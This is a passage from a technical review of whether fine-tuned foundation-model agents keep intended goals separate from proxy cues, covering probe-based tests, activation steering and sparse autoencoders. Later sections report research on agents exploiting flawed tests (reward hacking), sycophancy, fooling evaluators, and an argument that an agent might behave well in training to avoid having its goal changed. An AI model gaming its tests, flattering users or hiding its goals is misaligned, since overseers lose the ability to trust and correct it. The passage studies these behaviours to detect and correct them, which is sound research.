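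Driess and colleagues instead block the action expert's gradients from reaching the VLM, and train the VLM to predict movements as tokens at the same time. The VLM can then learn about movement without absorbing the errors of a randomly initialized action expert. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *APT* that the block is unnecessary if the expert is first trained on its own. They trained it to predict movements from images without instructions, then added the instructions and trained the whole model. On LIBERO tasks with moved objects or new requests, average success was 19% when they protected the VLM and 27% when they let it change, compared with 0% for π0.

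Most of these studies measure how well a robot performs a task, not which of two matched cues it follows. Freezing a VLM preserves any separation it has between the cues, but the action expert still has to learn from the matched data which cue to use. SmolVLA normally keeps both its VLM and its image encoder frozen. But when Gerigk and colleagues paired each task with a different background colour, the version with an older VLM followed the background in every crossed trial.

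## How can one test whether a given agent still separates the cues?

Researchers found most of these failures by rearranging the task, which isn't always practical. For a game agent, someone would have to build crossed levels. But a tester who has the weights of both the agent and its base model (the pretrained network it started from) can look for the cues directly.

### The procedure

1. Collect inputs from outside the task in which the two cues vary independently, with all combinations equally common. Photographs, drawings and screenshots of other games will do. Set some aside for testing.
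2. Fit a linear probe for each cue on the base model's activations at one layer.
3. Apply the same probes, unchanged, to the agent's activations at that layer.
4. Fit new probes on the agent, using the same inputs.
5. Estimate a vector for each cue in the agent's activations. Then shift the activations along the difference between the two vectors while the agent processes ordinary frames from its task, and see whether its action changes.

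Unlike the action margin and attention knockout used in the camera-angle experiments, this doesn't require crossed versions of the agent's own task.

Steps 2 to 4 closely follow a test in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base language models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He or she then applied each probe to two models fine-tuned from the same base. The direction that separates the two kinds of request had rotated by 17° to 35° during fine-tuning, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A large angle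 between the old and new directions is therefore weak evidence of damage, and measuring how well the old probe works is a better test. The fine-tuning data in this study didn't pair two cues, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't show what it would find after fine-tuning on matched cues.

Step 5 needs care because the direction used to read a cue may not be the one that changes it. In the worked example, the activations after fine-tuning were (4a + 3b, b), and the probe for a had the weights (¼, −¾). Moving the activations along those weights changes the reading of b more than the reading of a. The vector that changes only a is (4, 0). A tester can find it by averaging the activations over all inputs with a = +1, subtracting the average over those with a = −1, and halving the result. The same calculation for b gives (3, 1), so the contrast direction is (4, 0) − (3, 1) =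 (1, −1).

Suppose that the agent's action depends on w_a·a + w_b·b, as in the two-weight model. A shift of size t along the contrast direction raises a by t and lowers b by t, so it changes the output by

t·(w_a − w_b).

Shifting the two cues by equal amounts in opposite directions tests whether the agent relies on one more than the other, which training data with matched cues can't determine. The sign of the change in output shows which cue has more influence. If the output doesn't change, the agent may be using neither cue or both equally. Shifting each cue separately distinguishes these cases.

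### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a vision-language model to play a variant of CoinRun in which the agent starts in the middle of each level. The coin and the end of the level are always on the same side, either left or right. A tester collects pictures of corridors, streets and other games. Each picture shows a coin on one side and an exit or dead end on either the same side or the opposite one.

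The table gives accuracy on the crossed pictures only, where guessing would give 50%.

| Probes (invented results) | Side of the coin | Side of the end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 82% |
| Agent, base model's probes | 91% | 57% |
| Agent, refitted probes | 94% | 79% |
| Agent, probes fitted on shuffled labels | 50% | 51% |
| Untrained network | 62% | 54% |
| Same architecture trained from scratch | 55% | 52% |

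Scoring the crossed pictures separately is important because overall accuracy can be high even when the cues have merged completely. If a network stored only a + b, a probe could still be right on every matched picture and half of the crossed ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

In this example, fine-tuning hardly changed how the agent represents the coin. The old probe for the level's end fails but a new one works, so fine-tuning did change how the agent represents the end. Both cues are much easier to decode from this agent than from the untrained network or the agent trained from scratch, so the separation probably came from pretraining.

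The tester then takes 200 frames from ordinary training levels, all with the coin and the end of the level on the right, and shifts the agent's activations on them. Each shift is large enough to change a probe's reading from one side to the other.

| Shift (invented results) | Frames in which the agent moves right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Coin towards the left, end further right | 100% |
| Coin further right, end towards the left | 12% |
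| Random direction of the same length | 98% |

The agent represents both cues but heads for the end of the level. The tester has found this out without a single level in which the coin is somewhere else. (These shifts also push one cue beyond its normal range, so the tester should check that smaller shifts, and shifts of one cue at a time, lead to the same conclusion.)

### What each outcome means

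| Base model's probes on the agent | Refitted probes | Shift along the contrast | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | Changes the action | Preserved and in use |
| Fail | Work | Changes the action | Moved but still separable |
| Fail | Fail | Not possible | Merged or lost |
| Work or fail | Work | No effect | Present but apparently unused |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports both kinds of probe failure. In one experiment, probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but the information was intact. A linear map plus a constant, fitted on pairs of old and new activations for the same inputs, restored performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. With a different training objective, newly fitted probes also failed, so the information was gone. Fitting a linear map requires no labels, so it is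 a convenient alternative to refitting the probes. But if the pairs came only from matched inputs, they wouldn't determine what the map does to the contrast, so the tester would still need crossed inputs.

When refitted probes fail too, testing them on matched inputs can help show whether the network has merged the cues or lost the information. If a probe succeeds on matched inputs but performs at chance on crossed ones, that suggests the cues have merged. If it fails on both, that suggests the network has lost the information, at least at that layer. *Excess Separability* (2026) stresses that such a failure shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at that point in the network. A nonlinear probe, or a probe at another layer, might still recover it.

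In some robot policies, a cue is present but mostly unused. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on LIBERO-Object, where the scene alone identifies the task. When they asked for another object in the scene, the robots still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two policies they probed, linear probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

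That accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read activations at the words of the instruction. Those words name the object, so almost any network that processes them would pass. A stronger test would probe the activations from which the policy produces its movement. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. Such a change can leave a cue decodable while reducing its influence.

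The position probed also mattered in language models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements were true, including statements with negations. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it until later training corrected them. By the middle layers, the correction was in the activations at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models where Laubrock traced the correction. A tester who probed only the statement could have missed much of the change.

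Laubrock also found that some models, when judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, often ranked the texts in the wrong order, although probes separated the two kinds well. An agent could use a cue backwards in the same way, and a shift would then change its action in the opposite direction to the expected one. That result would still mean that the cue influences the action.

### Why a successful probe needs controls

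A probe is trained separately on its own labels, so it can learn to extract a cue that the network's task never required. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports that networks encoded some properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. Information can pass from the input through the layers, where a probe can pick it up.

An untrained network provides a baseline for how well a cue can be decoded. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour can be decoded perfectly from a network with random weights, so decoding it perfectly from an agent wouldn't be evidence that pretraining taught the agent anything.

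An agent of the same architecture trained from scratch is a more demanding control. It has learned the same task from the same data, so any advantage of the fine-tuned agent must come from its starting point. The starting point made a large difference for one of the sentence models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. A probe identified a verb's tense with 82% accuracy when the model began with pretrained word vectors and 61% when it began with random ones (chance is 50%). If the agent trained from scratch separates the coin from the level's end as well as the fine-tuned agent does, the separation doesn't support the argument from pretraining.

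Training a probe on shuffled labels tests how much it can learn by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words by their part of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes on labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary, which a probe could learn only by memorizing words.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels |
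|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the larger one was also very good at memorizing, so its success is weaker evidence about the representation. A similar control for the coin pictures would give each background a random label and use it for every picture with that background.

Probes fitted on shuffled labels can also score well by luck. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, these probes had an average AUC of 0.49 over all layers, but the best layer in one case reached 0.62. Probes fitted on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77. Anyone who reports the best of many layers for the real probe should do the same for the shuffled one.

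A comparison with an untrained network is still needed when a probe scores low on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a random-label task dropped substantially when the probes used representations from an untrained model instead of a trained one. The random-label score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

### Why probes fitted on photographs may fail on game frames

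The pictures from outside the task may look nothing like game frames. If the base model's probes fail on game frames, fine-tuning may have moved the cue's representation, or the probes may never have worked on that kind of image.

Tsatsos encountered this problem with text. The base models' probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the kind of request they were trained on, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on requests from another collection. Their thresholds transferred even less well. One that caught 90% of harmful requests in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% in the second, because the scores there were lower overall. Similarly, a probe for the coin's side might label every game frame "left" because the game's flat colours shift all its scores. It could still rank frames with the coin on the right above the others, so the tester should compare AUC and set a new threshold before concluding that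 the agent has lost the cue.

Harmless changes to the input can also make a probe fail. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the states they were trained on, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after changes to the prompt. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered scores by a similar amount, so the drop wasn't evidence of an effect specific to those changes.

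The simplest safeguard is to run the base model's probes on game frames in the base model too. If they fail there, fine-tuning didn't cause the failure. Ordinary frames are enough for a first check, but the cues always match in them, so a coin probe could succeed by detecting the end of the level. A better check uses screenshots edited to put the coin on the other side. Editing a still image is much easier than building a playable level, and the agent never has to train on the edited images.

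### When a shift has no effect

Shifting a model's activations can change what it does. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding a probe's weights to the activations, or subtracting them, changed the targeted part of a model's description of a street, while the rest stayed accurate. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), shifting a robot policy's activations along a suitable direction makes it favour higher or lower values of a physical quantity.

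A shift with no effect is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examined a common version of the test, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found and check whether the model gets worse. The deletion usually didn't remove the information. In one network, a probe read the target with 98.7% accuracy before the deletion, and a newly fitted probe reached 98.8% afterwards.

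Suppose a network stores a cue y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the agent uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, although it depends entirely on the cue. Shifting only the first copy would fail in the same way. Estimating the shift from average differences helps, because they include both copies, but an agent may also use the cue from a different layer or position.

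Jiang therefore recommends removing one direction after another until no linear probe can detect the cue, then comparing the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the representations involved had seemed irrelevant in the simpler test. Removing both cues from a game agent in this way would be a good way to check any claim that it uses neither.

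The layer where a cue is easiest to read may also be the wrong place to intervene. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, deleting a direction did the most damage several layers before the layer where the probe was most accurate. The tester should try several layers, and must read and change the same activations. Some software returns a layer's activations before adding that layer's own contribution, so a probe and an intervention can act on different quantities without any error message.

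A large effect is also ambiguous, because the intervention may work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened. Random shifts of the same length help rule out general disruption, but they can't rule out a dormant pathway.

### Why sparse autoencoders may merge the cues

The procedure requires someone to know both cues in advance. A sparse autoencoder might help find them. This network learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and needs no labels because it is trained only to rebuild each activation accurately from a few of them. Each latent is a candidate feature of the model.

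The choice of data matters a great deal for matched cues. Suppose the model represents the coin and the level's end by two perpendicular unit vectors, f₁ and f₂. In frames from the task, both cues are present or both are absent, so if we ignore everything else, each activation is either f₁ + f₂ or zero. Two separate latents can reconstruct f₁ + f₂ perfectly with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between f₁ and f₂ can do so with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the merged latent. On a crossed frame with only the coin, that latent would produce ½f₁ + ½f₂ instead of f₁.

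An autoencoder fitted only on task data would therefore tend to merge the cues, even if the agent kept them perfectly separate. A tester could easily mistake this merger for a property of the agent. Fitting the autoencoder on broad data, where each cue often appears without the other, removes the main reason for the merger, but two other problems remain.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study autoencoders with too few latents. Their simplest examples have two features and one latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned just one of them. When they made the second feature appear only alongside the first, in 20% of the first feature's appearances, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing the two features reduced the average reconstruction error.

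Without a sparsity penalty or a constant term, the best latent has an exact solution. If the second feature accompanies the first in a share p of cases, the latent lies at an angle θ from the first feature, where

tan 2θ = 2p / (1 − p).

| How often the second feature accompanies the first | Amount of the second feature per unit of the first |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.97 |
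| 100% | 1 |

When the second feature was less likely to appear alongside the first, hedging worked in reverse, and the latent learned a negative amount of the second feature. When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it recovered both correctly despite the correlation. But real models probably represent more features than any autoencoder has latents, and hedging was still measurable in an autoencoder with 65,536 latents trained on a language model's activations.

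The second problem, absorption, affects autoencoders that have enough latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that seemed to respond to words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" carried its first-letter information instead. In the paper's toy model, one feature was active 25% of the time and another 5% of the time, always together with the first. The autoencoder learned a latent for the first feature that switched off whenever the second appeared, and a latent for the second that contained both. This gives perfect reconstruction with one active latent instead of two when both features are present. Even when the second feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the first latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

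Absorption could be particularly misleading for CoinRun. In data that combine photographs with game frames, coins appear in many places, but the end of a level always has a coin. The autoencoder might learn a "coin" latent that responds to coins everywhere except at the end of a level, and an "end of level" latent that includes the coin. A tester who sees that the "coin" latent is inactive there might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't represent the coin.

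Hedging gets worse as autoencoders get narrower, and absorption gets worse as they get wider, so changing the width reduces one problem but worsens the other. Limiting the number of active latents too strictly also causes mixing. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), an average of 11 of 50 features were active at once, but the autoencoder could use only five latents on average. It learned mixed features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

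In practice, training may not even produce the clean mergers that the theory predicts. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features, some of which appeared only alongside others. By strict definitions, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none merged any two. They reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but the latent closest to a typical feature usually had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Newer designs may do better than these basic autoencoders.

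In broad data, a notion specific to one game, such as the end of a level, may be too rare to get its own latent. If someone can already name the two cues, a linear probe trained on labelled crossed pictures is the safer choice. No autoencoder latent matched a linear probe in the first-letter experiments, and the probe's training can include the combinations of cues that the task leaves out.

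## Are foundation-model agents better placed than agents trained from scratch?

A foundation-model agent may run past the coin even if it can tell the coin from the end of the level. Which cue it follows depends partly on how strongly it learned to represent each one during pretraining.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose pretraining has produced a separate feature for each cue, one with strength 2 and the other with strength 1. Developers freeze these features and train only a head, starting from zero, on data in which the cues always match. If s is the cue with the stronger feature and r is the other cue, the output is

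f = w_s·2s + w_r·r.

Gradient descent changes w_s twice as fast as w_r. Training stops when the output on matched inputs is correct, at w_s = 0.4 and w_r = 0.2. The stronger cue contributes 80% of that output (0.4 × 2) and the weaker one contributes 20% (0.2 × 1). On a crossed input with s = +1 and r = −1, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent follows the stronger cue.

A probe could decode both cues perfectly throughout fine-tuning, because the features never change. The agent does what its designers wanted if the intended cue is stronger than the proxy, and otherwise competently pursues the proxy. In a foundation-model agent, the cues' starting strengths come from pretraining, while in an agent trained from scratch they come from the architecture and random initial weights. Whether foundation-model agents are better placed therefore depends largely on whether pretraining tends to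 make intended cues stronger than proxies.

### How much pretraining it takes to favour the intended cue

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned language models to sort sentences into two classes that always differed in both a linguistic property and a surface property. In one task, every sentence in the first class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. Pairing each of four linguistic properties with each of five surface properties gave 20 such tasks. The researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

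The researchers first checked that each model could learn each property from unambiguous examples and recognise it in new kinds of sentence. Most could, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the linguistic properties. The researchers excluded the models that failed, fine-tuned the rest on the matched data and tested them on crossed sentences.

Models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface property, even though they had passed the test for the linguistic one. Only the public version leaned towards the linguistic property, and it still often followed the surface one. The result also depended on which two properties were paired. For instance, few models relied on sentence length, but most relied heavily on capital letters.

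In these experiments, models could represent a cue long before they showed any tendency to use it. But more pretraining made the wrong choice easier to correct. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic property when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples showed the two cues apart. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely.

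### Reinforcement learning and the easier cue

Those models learned from labels, but many agents learn from rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). They gave GPT-2, a small language model, the opening of a film review with a short prefix that carried two cues. GPT-2 continued the review and earned reward for positive text when the intended cue was present and for negative text when that cue was absent.

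They measured how easily a probe could learn to detect each cue in GPT-2 before this training. Their measure, minimum description length (MDL), is the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's values with the help of a probe, so a lower MDL means an easier cue. They then calculated the ratio

MDL(proxy) / MDL(intended cue),

which is above 1 when the intended cue is the easier one. They also varied the share of training prompts that contained the proxy without the intended cue, starting from zero, where the cues matched perfectly. The table gives the share at which the model earned high reward on prompts of that crossed kind.

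| Intended cue | Proxy cue | MDL ratio | Crossed examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The top and bottom rows use the same two cues with their roles reversed. A dash is easy for GPT-2 to detect, but the number of spaces in the first 11 tokens is almost impossible to detect. The model followed the dash without any crossed examples when that was the intended cue, but half the training data had to be crossed before it would follow the number of spaces. Across all the tasks with perfectly matched cues, reward on crossed prompts rose with the MDL ratio. A larger GPT-2 and a second set of tasks gave similar results.

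Crossed examples, which showed the proxy without the intended cue, didn't always teach models to use the intended cue. Even after many of these examples, several models still did badly on prompts that had the intended cue without the proxy, a combination that never appeared in the training data. In the task with spaces, training with a large share of crossed examples made the model write negative text even when both cues were present, apparently because it had learned to act as if the intended cue never occurred.

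GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training had failed on prompts with neither cue. There seems to be no direct follow-up with a larger model. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although neither used matched cues. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed a language model's features less than supervised fine-tuning did. Smaller changes should help keep cues separate, but the result also suggests that reinforcement learning works mainly with features the model learned in pretraining.

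*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes which features became more active as reward rose during a short period of training. Most of them responded to paragraph breaks, new lines and markers between reasoning steps, and the activity of one paragraph-break feature correlated with reward at 0.93. The training had mostly made the final answer easier for the grader to find. We would expect this result if reinforcement learning first strengthens whatever is easy to use.

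### The closest matched comparison

The cleanest test would train two agents with the same architecture on the same data, in which the two cues always appear together, starting one from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. None of the robot and game studies above made this comparison, and perhaps no published experiment has.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Coloring the Blank Slate* with models that rewrite sentences. In one task, a model turned a statement into a question. For "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", the correct question starts with "Has", because English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, would give "Hasn't". In every training example that required a question, both rules picked the same word. The models also saw sentences where the rules would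 pick different words, but only had to copy them unchanged. In a second task, models turned active sentences into passive ones, and in every training example that required this change, the object was also the second noun phrase.

The table shows how often models moved the right word in crossed English sentences. T5 and mT5 are pretrained language models, and mT5 is multilingual. For the versions that started from random weights, the figures are the best scores reached at any point in training.

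| Model | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 7% | 4% |
| T5 with random weights | 48% | 25% |
| T5, pretrained | 87% | 100% |
| mT5 with random weights | 50% | 25% |
| mT5, pretrained | 99% | 100% |

The small transformer almost always used the simpler rule. The larger models with random weights didn't follow either rule consistently and almost never got a whole crossed sentence right, perhaps because the training set was too small for them. The results therefore don't quite compare two equally competent models with different goals, but they do show that the architecture alone doesn't produce the intended rule.

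Pretraining probably did not give the models the answer directly. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data for neighbouring statements and questions that would separate the two rules, and found none. They estimated that all of mT5's pretraining included about two such pairs. Its preference must therefore have come mostly from other evidence about how sentences work.

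Pretraining also favoured the intended cue in the earlier image experiment with matched digits and photographs. In both experiments, though, the intended cue was central to the pretraining task. Predicting text requires tracking grammar, and learning from photographs of objects requires representing those objects. An agent's designers may want it to follow a cue that pretraining made less prominent.

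### Finding and correcting the goal

Even when a foundation-model agent follows the wrong cue, its developers can start from probes fitted on the base model, as in the previous section. An agent trained from scratch has no base model, and photographs cannot be used to separate the cues in a network trained on only one game. Its developers would have to edit game frames instead, and might find that the network barely represents the weaker cue.

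Developers can also tell a language model which cue they mean. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, using examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which two cues always matched, such as whether a review was positive and whether it was about a film.

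When the two cues pointed to different answers, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions chose the less conventional cue in 30.5% of cases, averaged over the tasks. Adding an instruction that named this cue raised the figure by 24.2 percentage points, so the model still followed the other cue almost half the time. Adding examples that separated the cues raised it by 21.1 points. For the original GPT-3, the instruction lowered the figure by 2.4 points. Instructions helped least when the model already strongly preferred the other cue. For instance, the instruction-trained model kept judging reviews by sentiment when told to use punctuation.

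An agent trained from scratch on a game usually has no way to receive such instructions, but it may still be correctable. The agents that failed in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues still pursued the proxy goal capably on levels that separated the two goals. Their skills were intact, so a correction had to change only their goal.

### More concepts, more rival goals

Broad pretraining also adds to the number of proxies an agent could follow. Suppose the intended cue has a feature of strength 2, and n proxies that match it throughout training each have strength 1. With frozen features and a head trained from zero, the intended cue gets a share of the influence equal to

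4 / (4 + n).

If all n proxies disagree with the intended cue at once, the output in the direction of the intended cue is (4 − n)/(4 + n). This is 0.6 with one proxy, zero with four and negative with five, so the proxies together can outweigh an intended cue that is twice as strong as any one of them.

A CoinRun agent trained from scratch can learn to pursue walls, coins or a direction of movement. A language-model agent may also represent what its developers will measure, how they'll react and how its own training works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes several goals that such knowledge makes possible. If people reward answers they wrongly believe to be true, a model could learn to be as convincing as possible. It could also learn to maximise the reward that a supervisor records, which is a goal about the feedback process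 rather than the task. Because many tasks require resources, it could also learn a general goal of acquiring them.

They also address the hope that a capable model will understand what its developers wanted and adopt that goal. They reply that gradient descent, not the model, selects the model's goals. It favors goals with low training error and properties such as simplicity, and a goal can have these without being the one the developers intended. If several goals fit the training data equally well, training won't automatically favor the intended one just because the model understands it.

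Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent that plans ahead and knows it is in training might do well there to stop developers from changing its goal and to make them more likely to deploy it. Almost any long-term goal could then produce high reward, so good behaviour in training would reveal very little about which goal the agent has. This is an argument about future systems rather than an experimental result, but a foundation model is much closer to having the necessary knowledge than a network that has only played one game.

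### Cues that pretraining never separated

Some cues, such as an invented symbol that marks the exit or a rule about when a level ends, exist in only one game. These cues can't have appeared in varied combinations in pretraining data. If the intended cue and the proxy are both specific to the game, the argument from pretraining gives no reason to expect a foundation-model agent to do better than one trained from scratch.

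If only one of the two cues is familiar from pretraining, the agent may favour that one. This could help in CoinRun, where the familiar cue, the coin, is also the intended one. But if the designers wanted an agent to reach an invented exit symbol that always had a coin beside it, pretraining would favour the coin, which is now the proxy, and an agent trained from scratch might do better. The nearest evidence is the experiment with dashes and spaces. GPT-2 could hardly detect whether the number of spaces was even, and it relied on the easier cue whether or not the designers intended that.

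### "The task is done" and "the evaluator approves"

The pairs of cues that matter most for language-model agents are often abstract. For example, a coding agent might earn reward when its program passes a set of tests. If the tests are always right, "the task is done" and "the evaluator approves" are either both true or both false in every training example. Ordinary text often separates them, as in stories about a student who cheats and passes or a correct proof that a journal rejects. A pretrained model should therefore be able to represent the two separately.

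*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests a similar question. It uses 60 pairs of sentences from outside programming to find a direction in a model's activations for the one idea that differs within each pair, such as whether an automatic evaluator will check the work. The directions for taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and expecting evaluation each classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly. This was an easy test because the held-out pairs came from the same collection. An agent may also recognise an idea in a sentence without acting on it.

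Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users, has gone further by changing how models behave. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user states an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks the model for its own. Agreeing with a true claim is correct and pleases the user, whereas agreeing with a false one only pleases the user. The researchers used equal numbers of true and false claims and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without a hint.

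They then calculated a direction for each kind of agreement from average differences in activations. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the model represented little more than agreement in general. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected its agreement with true ones. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

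*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar separation between truthfulness and sycophancy. Strengthening the truthful direction improved factual accuracy without changing sycophancy, and changing the sycophancy direction affected sycophancy but not accuracy.

The separation is less clear in other work. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In one Gemma model, the directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both behaviours about equally well. In a Llama model, each direction was much better at changing its own behaviour than the other. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither model had a usable linear direction for giving in when a user objects. So whether two related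 ideas have separate directions seems to depend on the model and the pair.

Researchers can also misread the directions they find. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites evidence that two directions at right angles may not be independent when someone changes one of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) looks at moments when an agent either exploits its grader or submits a failing solution. Both usually come near the end of a stretch of reasoning, so the paper considers whether one of its directions mostly represents finishing the turn.

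### Evidence from agents that exploit their tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the most direct evidence on task completion and approval in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests that it could fool in three ways. A more complete set measured whether its programs really worked. The two cues matched only partly, because correct programs passed both sets but exploits passed only the incomplete one. Passing the incomplete tests, which served as approval, always earned the reward, so training favoured approval instead of leaving the choice between the cues open.

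By the end, the model passed the incomplete tests 86% of the time but the complete ones only 12% of the time. At intervals during training, the researchers showed it a fixed set of programs and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. For each question, they used the model's answers to find a direction in its activations just before it answered. On new examples, these directions separated high from low scores with an AUC of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for approval and 0.85 for exploits.

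Removing all three directions reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. The model's coding accuracy without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%. The directions therefore affected what the agent did. But removing them also increased ordinary failures, and because the researchers removed them together, the experiment doesn't show that anyone could stop the agent from pursuing approval without also affecting its pursuit of correctness.

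It is also unclear how much of this came from pretraining. Beigi and colleagues fitted the directions to a late version of the model, at step 200. With these directions, they could decode correctness from about step 22, approval from step 43 and exploits from step 96. This suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened these features or even built them, but the directions may simply fit earlier versions of the model badly. Fitting new directions to the model as it was before reinforcement learning would help to settle this.

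*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides better evidence that the base model already has a useful representation. In a number puzzle, the reward favoured peeking, a prohibited shortcut. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising activity along a direction associated with peeking reduced the rate to 0.4% or less. Honest solutions reached 48–60% when the direction came from the model in training, and 71% when it came from a frozen copy of the base model. Penalising a random direction had no such effect.

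After this training, newly fitted probes could still detect peeking almost perfectly. Penalising the direction had changed the model's behaviour without erasing the distinction between peeking and not peeking, which developers would want if they plan to keep monitoring the model.

The distinction can also make an unwanted behavior easier to relearn. Beigi and colleagues switched a model that exploited its flawed tests 40% of the time to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits as well as before when asked. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained exploitation reappeared in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

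Pretraining on text therefore seems to give many language models separate representations of correctness and approval, and some of these can steer an agent. Even so, in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. None of these studies trained an agent on tasks where completion and approval always matched, so they don't show which of the two it would follow if the reward favoured neither.

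### Using the pretrained model outside the agent

A pretrained model can also act as a judge for an agent trained from scratch. The agent then doesn't need to start with a good representation of both cues. Fine-tuning also doesn't affect how well the judge separates the cues, because the judge stays unchanged.

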